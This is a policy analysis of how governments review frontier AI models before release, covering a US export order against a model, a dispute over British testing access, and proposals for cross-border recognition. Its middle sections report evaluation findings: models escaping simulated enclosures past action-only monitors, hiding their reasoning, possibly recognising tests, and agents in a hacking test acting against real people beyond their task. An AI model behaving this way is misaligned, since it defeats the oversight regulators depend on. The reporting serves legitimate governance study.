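| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, under the June order |
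| Who are the trusted partners? | The government has not published a list |
| May developers share models with foreign governments? | Unclear |

The leaked definition in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before they spread, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Open models may have been left out because they have usually been weaker than the best closed ones. But if an open model caught up, the kind of release that is hardest to reverse would get the least review. A developer could also avoid the framework by publishing its model's files, although it would give away what it hopes to sell.

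Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, which would leave American allies to guess how the review works. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. By then, the question had already led to a dispute with Britain.

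### Britain's testers have to wait

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The American official thought it was reasonable to ask to go first "because they're American companies".

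The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had said in June that both governments tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. The official's claim is true of Fable only if the Americans tested it first, and Anthropic did not say which government did.

Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. It had already released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to the British institute, and said it was working with the government to expand access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. This was the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

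The institute had no power to require access. Britain had passed no law that might have annoyed the US government or the companies, so avoiding stricter regulation does not guarantee access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again share models with the institute before release. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation. The evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's report, and nobody has published a rule that would stop the White House making the same request again.

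### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime. He concedes that no single step created one. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a government request as optional.

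Officials' statements support this. One told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, was asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026).

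The White House's denial is correct about the June order itself, which does not require a licence. OpenAI broke no law by launching GPT-5.6, and it would not obviously have broken one by launching two weeks earlier. The government also cleared the model fairly quickly. To test whether participation is voluntary in practice, a developer would have to decline a request and launch anyway. Anthropic came closest when it declined to withdraw Fable, and it received the export order the same day.

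The most capable closed American models now seem to need approval before release in practice, if not in law. Developers may be worse off than under a formal licensing law, which would normally tell them what standard to meet, how long the regulator has to decide and where they can appeal. Lutnick's letter did not explain its security concern, and Kessler told Congress that this type of letter does not need sign-off from the other departments that review export licences.

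It is also uncertain whether the Commerce Department had the power to send it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm says these grounds have never before been used to restrict every foreigner in the world.

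Lawyers also disagree about whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

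Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay doubts that this is enough to make access an export, because export rules let companies release the machine-readable form of a program to foreigners in the United States even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it.

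Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic and finds the legal basis plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But a ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to settle the question.

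The critics mostly accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework with real standards and a defined process. Conner says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

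Conner's main fear is favouritism. A president could, in secret, approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. No evidence has emerged that either has happened, but Anthropic had reason to wonder about its own treatment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated when the export order arrived. A simpler explanation for why OpenAI fared better is that it had been working with the government on its release since before the shutdown and accepted the limits the government requested.

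### A first authority without a treaty

In these episodes, the developer's home government decided first, although no other government had agreed to this. The United States could decide first because its courts have jurisdiction over the companies, most of their staff and much of their equipment.

While the export order was in force, no customer in Paris or Seoul could use Fable, whatever the French and South Korean governments thought of it. When the order ended, those governments had no duty to let the model in. The EU could still have sought to restrict it under the AI Act, and China could still have required its own filing. This most closely resembles the arrangement in which a first refusal binds other countries but a first approval does not, except that they never agreed to be bound.

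In practice, American clearance was still enough to release a model in most of the world. Fable was back in nearly all its markets the day after Lutnick withdrew the order, because few governments require approval before a release. Most countries had no review of their own, so Fable's quick return doesn't show that they trusted the American one.

The government's initial acceptance of Fable did not last. According to Anthropic's side, officials knew about the launch and let it go ahead, then reversed course three days later. The voluntary system gave the company only this lack of objection, which is weaker than a formal approval. Other countries can rely on a first authority's approval only if they know when it has been given and what would lead the authority to withdraw it.

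The arrangement prevented forum shopping. Anthropic could not take Fable to a friendlier regulator in London or Dublin, because the order forbade offering it to users there. Moving the model's files to a foreign data centre would also have been an export, and a much clearer case of one than remote use. A company could in theory build its next model abroad, but it would first have to move its researchers and find the computing power. Anthropic's only realistic options were to sue or to negotiate with the government that had refused it.

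Users can still choose a different model. If Anthropic's tests are right, a criminal who wanted the abilities in Amazon's report could have got them from Kimi K2.7 while Fable was offline. The American government can decide first for American companies, but Chinese companies answer to Beijing. Assigning each developer to its home state therefore leaves at least two first authorities with different standards, and attackers can use any model the more permissive one allows.

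A home state also reviews models with its own interests in mind. The June order's benchmark measures hacking ability, and the White House said it wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners got new models. That is a sensible aim for an American agency, but an approval given once American banks and power companies have patched their software doesn't show whether British hospitals have patched theirs. A British regulator bound by that approval would have to accept a model before its own country had time to prepare.

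The September request went further, because it affected who could check the American decision. A regulator that cannot test a model has little to base an objection on, even if it has a right to object like the one for EU medicines. The White House asked Britain to wait, not to stop testing. A wait of a few days would do little harm, but the reports gave no time limit, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to American customers while the British institute still had no access to it.

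## How frontier AI differs from asylum: decision quality, entry points and incentives

The White House wanted to test Anthropic's models before Britain did because Anthropic is an American company. The European regimes have other ways of deciding which country goes first, and they differ just as much in what the other countries must then accept.

| Case | Who picks the first authority | What binds other countries | Who may object | What happened |
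|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum (Dublin) | Ranked criteria, such as family ties, visas and border crossings | Final refusals, in most countries; approvals do not | The country asked to take the person, and the courts | About 15 transfers per 100 requests in 2025 |
| Crypto licences | The company, by where it registers | Approvals only | Other countries, later, over the firm's conduct | EU reviewers found that Malta had approved a firm too hastily |
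| Data protection | The company, by where it sets up | The final decision, for or against | All authorities concerned, before the decision | Objections added about €1.55 billion to three fines |
| Medicines, mostly generics | The company | Approvals; after a dispute, the joint decision either way | Countries the company lists, over serious health risks | Formal objections stopped about 7 in 1,000 applications |
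| Newest medicines | Nobody; all go to one EU agency | The EU's decision, either way | Every member state, in committee | About four in five applications succeeded in 2025 |
| Driver assistance | The company | Nothing until an EU vote, then the result | Every country, by withholding recognition | Tesla cut its speed margin from 50 to 10 percent |
| American AI models, 2026 | The developer's home government steps in | A refusal, in practice | Nobody | Two models went offline worldwide for 18 days |

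In four of these seven cases, the company can in effect choose its examiner. None of the seven makes both approvals and refusals by one country's regulator binding on all other countries with no right to object, so a first-decision rule for AI would go further than any of them.

Asylum, the usual comparison for such a rule, is probably the case least like frontier AI. Asylum officials are better placed than AI regulators to judge their cases, asylum seekers have less control than developers over who examines them, and an asylum approval is worth much less outside the country that grants it than approval of an AI release would be.

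### Who can test a frontier model

Every Dublin country has officials who can interview an asylum applicant, read about the country of origin and decide the claim, although they disagree a great deal. Most countries have nobody who could examine a frontier model and reach a decision about it.

More than a dozen governments, including those of Kenya, Brazil and Israel, have set up or joined an AI safety institute since 2023. But when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only body outside the United States given access to judge its safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Within a week, AISI published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

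The American testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that this is too little to assess models reliably and that Congress should provide at least $100 million a year. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The center's director resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the center "tiny" and reports that by November it still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

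The British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, nearly six times the American one, and more than 100 technical staff. The American figure leaves out the NSA, which surely has far more people who understand hacking but probably few who understand pathogens. The EU's AI Office had over 125 staff that year, but many worked on funding research or on other parts of the AI Act, and only a small unit oversees the riskiest models.

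The authorities best able to test frontier models are mostly not the ones with the power to decide on their release. Britain has the strongest public testing body of the three but cannot stop a release, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The EU can restrict a model but has few testers. The United States took two models offline after Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak to officials. Sexton points out that the order did not follow a systematic finding that Fable was riskier than other models. A first-decision rule would let whichever authority had the legal power make the binding decision, however little testing it could do.

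Even the British institute's capacity is fragile. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its work only around the start of October. Pausing was responsible, but if a rule had tied developers to the institute from the day they filed, some would have had to wait with no other regulator to go to.

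The shortage of testers also affects the three-regulator calculation. Authorities that cannot run their own tests will rely on the British institute, a private evaluator or the developer's own safety report, so they will tend to overlook the same dangers. They would then differ mainly in how strictly they read the same evidence, and in that version of the example a ban on retries stopped no unsafe models.

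### What an expert verdict is worth

Better funding would help, but even the best-informed examiners are unsure of their conclusions. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests frontier models.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims the company did not intend. In an assessment METR published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods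 would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The reason for the verdict matters a great deal to any country that has to rely on it. If a model is safe because of good safeguards, its successor may well be safe too, but when a model is safe because it can't yet do serious harm, the verdict is almost no evidence about the next model, which may arrive a few months later.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the published report would therefore have been more reassured than METR was.

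METR had much better access for its next review, on the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a law required regulators to refuse any model that crossed such a threshold, two careful examiners could agree about the danger and still issue opposite decisions because they disagreed about whether the model had crossed it.

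Anthropic also redacted a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping rival developers. That is a fair commercial reason, but the redactions leave outsiders with METR's conclusions and only part of the evidence for them. The full evidence might not have settled the matter either, because much of the removed material had several plausible readings and researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it.

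Examiners can also run out of hard enough tests, whereas the Dutch vehicle authority could keep driving Tesla's cars until it was satisfied. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR (2026) could not set a limit without building more hard tasks. It relied instead on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

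Some of the methods examiners rely on are getting weaker. A common safeguard is to have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked how well this works in the British institute's pre-release model tests. They found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

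AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute found nothing that can yet fully replace visible reasoning. A regulator that approves a model on condition that the developer monitors it therefore relies on a safeguard that may become less effective with each new generation.

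Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations of its own, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may detect tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use. Models could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

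Testing is still useful. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, CEPA reports. But regulators generally learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If testers get a model to help with a weapon, they know it can, but if they don't, the model may be harmless or they may not have asked in the right way.

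Other countries therefore have a reason to give more weight to a refusal that identifies a specific danger than to an approval. They would still need to check the refusal, because the American order against Fable also rested on a specific jailbreak, and weaker models turned out to find the same flaws.

### When a trusted first certificate is wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when other countries rely on a respected regulator that has made a mistake. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies it first, and others usually accept the certificate after a lighter check. Boeing could not shop for a lenient regulator because it had to go to the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had as good a reputation as any.

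In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The company made MCAS more powerful during development, but some FAA staff who needed to know did not find out. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed.

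A faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA told pilots how to respond but left the aircraft in service. That December its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

China grounded the MAX the next day, the EU the day after, and the United States on 13 March. China and the EU could move first because they had accepted the aircraft's certificate but kept the power to ban it from their own airspace. Under a first-decision rule without an objection right, they would have had to wait for the FAA. The wait would have been only a day or two if the FAA had still acted on 13 March, but part of the pressure on it came from most of the world having already grounded the aircraft.

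Other authorities also stopped relying on the FAA to judge the repair. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The EU's aviation agency did its own review, added a few conditions and cleared the plane ten weeks after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

Countries have accepted each other's aircraft certificates for decades, and flying has become extremely safe in that time, so two crashes don't prove that recognition was a mistake. A full second examination in Europe might also have missed the problem, since Boeing had not been open about MCAS with its own regulator.

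But authorities could at least ground the MAX. Airlines had fewer than 400 of them, and each could be identified by its registration number and parked. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is even easier to withdraw, as Fable's shutdown showed. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the files that hold what it learned in training. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that anyone can copy the weights and run the model without its safeguards. A right to object after release is therefore very useful for a model on a company's servers but of very little use for one with published weights. For models with published weights, other countries need a say before the first approval takes effect.

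### A border crossing is hard to choose and a filing address is easy

The Dublin criteria are hard to manipulate but often hard to prove. An AI developer's records make it easy to prove where it filed or registered, but the developer can choose those places freely.

| Possible entry point for a model | What a developer must do to change it |
|---|---|
| Where it files | Send the documents to another regulator |
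| Where it first launches | Open the service in one country a day before the rest |
| Where it has a subsidiary | Register a company and hire a few people |
| Where it trains the model | Rent computing power elsewhere for the next one |
| Where the people in charge of the model work | Move its executives and researchers |

The first three would hardly restrict anyone. The launch market is a weaker constraint than it seems, because a developer can launch an online service in Malta one day and everywhere else the next.

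Training is harder to move, but companies already consider the law when they choose where to do technical work. In *AI regulation* (Theoretical Inquiries in Law), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and then offered the service to Europeans as well. They think AI companies may have a similar reason to train their models outside the EU, because it is unclear whether European copyright law covers training that happens elsewhere. A developer that moved its training for copyright reasons could also move it to get a more lenient safety regulator.

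Only the last entry point would really tie a developer to one country. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and both governments can stop them, as the American export order showed and China's draft export controls suggest. CEPS notes that models with published weights also come overwhelmingly from these two countries. If each developer's home government decided first, developers could do almost no forum shopping over the most capable models, at least until some research moved elsewhere.

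If each developer's home country made the binding decision, about 190 other countries would have to accept decisions made in Washington or Beijing, or stay out of the agreement. If only the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada joined, few developers besides Mistral in France would be based in a member country. The agreement could assign the remaining developers as Dublin does by default, to the first country where they apply, but that default would then cover most of the cases that mattered, and developers would be free to choose the country.

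### What an approval is worth, and who pays for a mistake

Asylum gives someone the right to live only in the country that grants it, so the country with the highest approval rate is not always the most attractive to applicants. A developer doesn't mind which country approves its model, as long as the approval is quick and gives it access to the markets it wants.

Ireland has about 5.4 million people and the EU about 450 million. An Irish approval that counted only in Ireland would be somewhat useful to a developer. If it counted across the EU, it would open a market more than 80 times as large and be as useful as a German approval. Binding approvals therefore make small countries with lenient regulators much more attractive to developers.

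The consequences of a wrong decision also fall on different people. A government that wrongly grants asylum bears most of them itself. Under Dublin, governments have therefore tried to get rid of cases, and Italy almost stopped taking people back. AI applicants bring offices, tax revenue and prestige, while much of the harm from a wrongful approval would occur in other countries, so governments would be more likely to compete for these cases than to avoid them.

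Suppose a wrongly approved model does €1 billion of damage, spread evenly across the EU's population. Ireland's share would be about €12 million. If the developer's office brought the country €50 million in wages and taxes, an Irish government that cared only about its own residents would be better off approving the model, even if it foresaw the damage. Real ministers also care about their neighbours and their country's reputation. They would rarely know that a model was dangerous, but the money from the office would give them a reason not to investigate too closely.

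Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a form of regulatory capture in which companies share some of what they gain from weak rules with the country that offers them, while other countries bear the harm. In their account, Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the jobs gave it reason to go further, which prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match some of its incentives. The evidence on Irish data protection is more mixed. The Irish authority has imposed some of the largest fines in Europe, though often after other regulators objected.

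A large country has more to lose from its own mistakes. The United States has so many potential targets for an AI-assisted attack that its government has a strong selfish reason to be careful. But it can also be too careful, to the detriment of people in other countries. The foreign customers who lost access to Fable in June could not vote in American elections. If refusals bound every country, governments would find it easier to refuse models that mostly benefited foreigners.

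Developers have one reason for restraint that asylum seekers lack. An asylum seeker normally makes one claim and needs it to succeed, while a company expects to submit models for years and to deal with the same governments over tax, competition and privacy. Getting a doubtful model approved by a lenient regulator could damage its relations with 26 others. This should discourage blatant shopping, but probably not a quiet preference for a helpful regulator.

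### Do AI developers shop at all?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, has the best data on how developers respond to regulators. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for Britain.

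This makes 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if its developer held it back from both places. GovAI attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as too little computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text products. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and Britain in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

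The four companies behaved quite differently. Meta had the highest rates, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in Britain. Delays became rarer over time, and no publicly released model came late to Europe in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies got better at compliance and that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

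Euronews (2026) reports that companies also commonly blame the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms. GovAI found no strong evidence that either had delayed a model, though the AI Act's duties for these models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. Companies have an interest in blaming laws they want to change, and GovAI inferred the causes of delays from public sources, so its figures may reflect some of that blame. It calls its attributions tentative.

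None of these delays is forum shopping. A company that keeps a model out of Europe gives up European customers, at least for a while, and European regulators lose only the model. A forum shopper gives up much less, because it gets approval from a lenient country and still sells in the strict one. GovAI's data could not have revealed forum shopping, because they do not separate EU countries and they cover a period when European regulators did not approve models in advance. OpenAI's choice of Ireland is closer to forum shopping, but the company's motives are uncertain.

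The data show that developers react to how regulators behave as well as to the text of the law. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet developers held back fewer models from Britain. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower answers about what the law required. If a company will stay out of a market of 450 million people for a few months because it finds the regulators difficult, it would probably also open a small office to get an easier regulator. This is only an inference, because a company may instead withhold a product because it is unsure whether the product is legal, and an easier regulator would not remove that doubt.

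Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's article helps to separate the two kinds of behaviour by modelling regulation as a game in three steps. A government first regulates activity on its own territory. A company then complies, withdraws from the market, or evades the rules by moving the relevant activity to a more lenient country while hoping to serve customers in the strict one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to companies' conduct abroad.

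GovAI's cases are mostly withdrawals, some of them brief, while forum shopping is a kind of evasion. Evasion is easier for digital products than for cars or cement, because customs officers cannot seize a service at the border. The article nevertheless describes evasion as relatively rare, though it gives no count. It attributes this partly to companies expecting governments to respond. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give American investigators emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that removed the advantage of storing them abroad. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to developers anywhere if they supply the European market.

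Under a first-decision rule, the strict country would have promised to accept the lenient regulator's approvals, so it could not apply its own release rules to models approved there. Developers that now refrain from evading those rules because a strict government could stop them would be free to evade them openly.

The same rule would make withdrawal less common. A developer that found the EU's regulators difficult could get its model approved in a more lenient country covered by the agreement and launch in the EU the same day. Europeans would get some useful products sooner, along with some that their own regulators would have refused. But if the agreement covered only safety approvals, the EU's data protection law would still apply, and most of the 56 delays that GovAI attributes to regulation would probably have happened anyway.

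## Proposals for recognising AI approvals across borders

A country can use another country's judgment of an AI model without promising in advance to accept it. In late 2024, when the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss how the law should treat models built abroad. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to act itself in an emergency. The law would cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

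Under this plan, a developer would presumably go to its home regulator first, and British officials would then decide whether to trust the result. Britain treats medicines approved abroad similarly. A developer would gain little in Britain from choosing a regulator that British officials considered careless.

British officials would still need a way to tell good assurances from bad ones. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, officials have no legal right of access to models, so they can check a foreign regulator's work only if the developer agrees. An emergency power would also come too late if a developer had already published a model's weights. The experts suggested offering free tests and safety certificates to developers that publish weights. This should attract small companies, but probably not one that expected to fail the tests.

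Two years later Britain has no such law. In September 2026 the government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but was still considering narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country had put agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. Aviation already has a similar system. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short.

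Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these restrictions into law before it could be certified. International agreements often go unenforced because each government waits for another to impose the penalty, but under this version a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it.

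*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. National regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of risky models. The agency would set standards for these national systems and monitor compliance, eventually by inspecting data centres. Countries that failed to comply could not import the newest AI chips. Belfield expects governments to resist any country that tries to become a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

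Chips give the agency some leverage because only a few companies, all in the United States and allied countries, can make the most advanced ones. Countries also can't stockpile them for long, since new generations soon make them obsolete. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling, divide countries into those allowed the chips and those denied them, and increase tension with China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, but excluding China would leave out a major source of frontier models. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet in Anthropic's tests a Chinese model found the same software flaws as Fable.

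Both plans would set a minimum standard for national regulators, which would limit how lenient a developer's chosen regulator could be. But developers could still go to the most lenient country that met the standard, and other countries would not have to accept its decision on a particular model. In aviation, countries can demand more than the international minimum. Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after an airliner that had left the resort crashed in the Sinai desert.

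The penalties also seem too heavy for ordinary mistakes. If a certified country approved one model after a careless review, taking away its certificate would punish every AI company there. The organisation would more likely publish a critical report, as EU reviewers did with Malta's crypto licence. The threat is hardly credible against the United States, because few governments would ban all goods made with the help of American AI.

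Trager and colleagues mention a smaller measure that addresses forum shopping more directly. Countries that jointly control exports of weapons technology have a "no undercut" policy, meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. AI regulators could agree on a similar policy for refusals without accepting each other's approvals.

### Sandboxes and private certifiers

EU law already provides for one form of cross-border recognition for AI. The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which companies develop or test products with a regulator's guidance before launch. Under Article 58, the Commission must ensure that taking part in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects across the Union.

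Developers have some room to choose among national sandboxes. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that these sandboxes may interpret the Act differently and that companies may respond with "sandbox arbitrage". Governments have a reason to compete, since an early, helpful sandbox can attract AI businesses to a country. Ahern wants the European Commission and the board of national representatives to issue common rules, while leaving the sandboxes under national control.

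However, companies gain little from completing a sandbox. Sandboxes are voluntary, and completing one does not create a legal presumption that the product complies with the Act. They are meant mainly for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that filters job applicants, not for decisions about releasing frontier models. If companies shop around for sandboxes despite these limits, that would be strong evidence that they would also shop for regulators in a system where one country's approval gave access to every market.

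Under private regulation, developers would choose their regulator more openly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government license and supervise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers would join voluntarily, and those that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that governments should try out different approaches.

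But a certifier that refuses a developer loses a customer, much as a strict pollution auditor in Gujarat did. Public distrust might do little to restrain a lenient certifier, because the developer would get legal protection whether or not anyone respected the certificate. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", but their effect would depend largely on whether the government would withdraw a careless certifier's licence when large developers relied on it.

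Ball proposes certifying the whole company instead of each model, because developers now update their models almost weekly. This should somewhat reduce shopping for lenient regulators, for the same reason that a single lead authority does in data protection.

Ball's plan offers protection only in the country that adopts it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests making certificates count abroad by extending to AI the international accreditation networks that already support mutual recognition of certificates for other products. Companies would then avoid repeating checks in every country. But they could also look for the most lenient certifier in any of those countries, unless the networks checked how strict certifiers were as well as how competent.

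| Proposal | Who picks the first authority | What binds other countries | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|
| British reliance on foreign assurances | The developer, by where it is based | Nothing | Britain, in an emergency |
| Certified countries | The developer, by where it is based | A duty to keep out AI from uncertified countries | The organisation, against a whole country; governments, at their own borders |
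| International agency and chip controls | The developer, by where it works | A duty not to sell chips to countries that fail | The agency, against a country's system |
| EU sandboxes | The developer, within the sandboxes' entry rules | Recognition of taking part, which is not an approval | National authorities, once the product is on sale |
| Private certifiers | The developer | Nothing, unless governments agree to recognise certificates | The government that licensed the certifier |

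### How far shared testing has come

Developers would have less reason to shop for lenient regulators if regulators everywhere reached similar conclusions about the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is working on part of this. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since concentrated on the science of testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China.

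It ran a pilot exercise in joint testing when it started. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues note in *Looking Ahead* (2025) that Britain's institute also tested models before release with partners in the United States, Japan and Singapore. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members agreed on several principles, which appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. The members and companies at the meeting could not agree on how flexible a standard report should be, and they left open whether every test should come with an account of how the measured ability could cause harm.

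In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside testers, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers choosing suitable tests, using comparable settings and scoring, getting a model to perform as well as it can, and keeping proper records. This is useful because two laboratories can otherwise get different results just by giving a model different tools or more time.

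Canada's institute argued in a companion paper that testers should be as open as possible but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons and methods for getting around safeguards. That makes sense for publication, but a foreign regulator would need many of those details to check a result. Any agreement between regulators to rely on each other's tests therefore also needs a secure way to share them.

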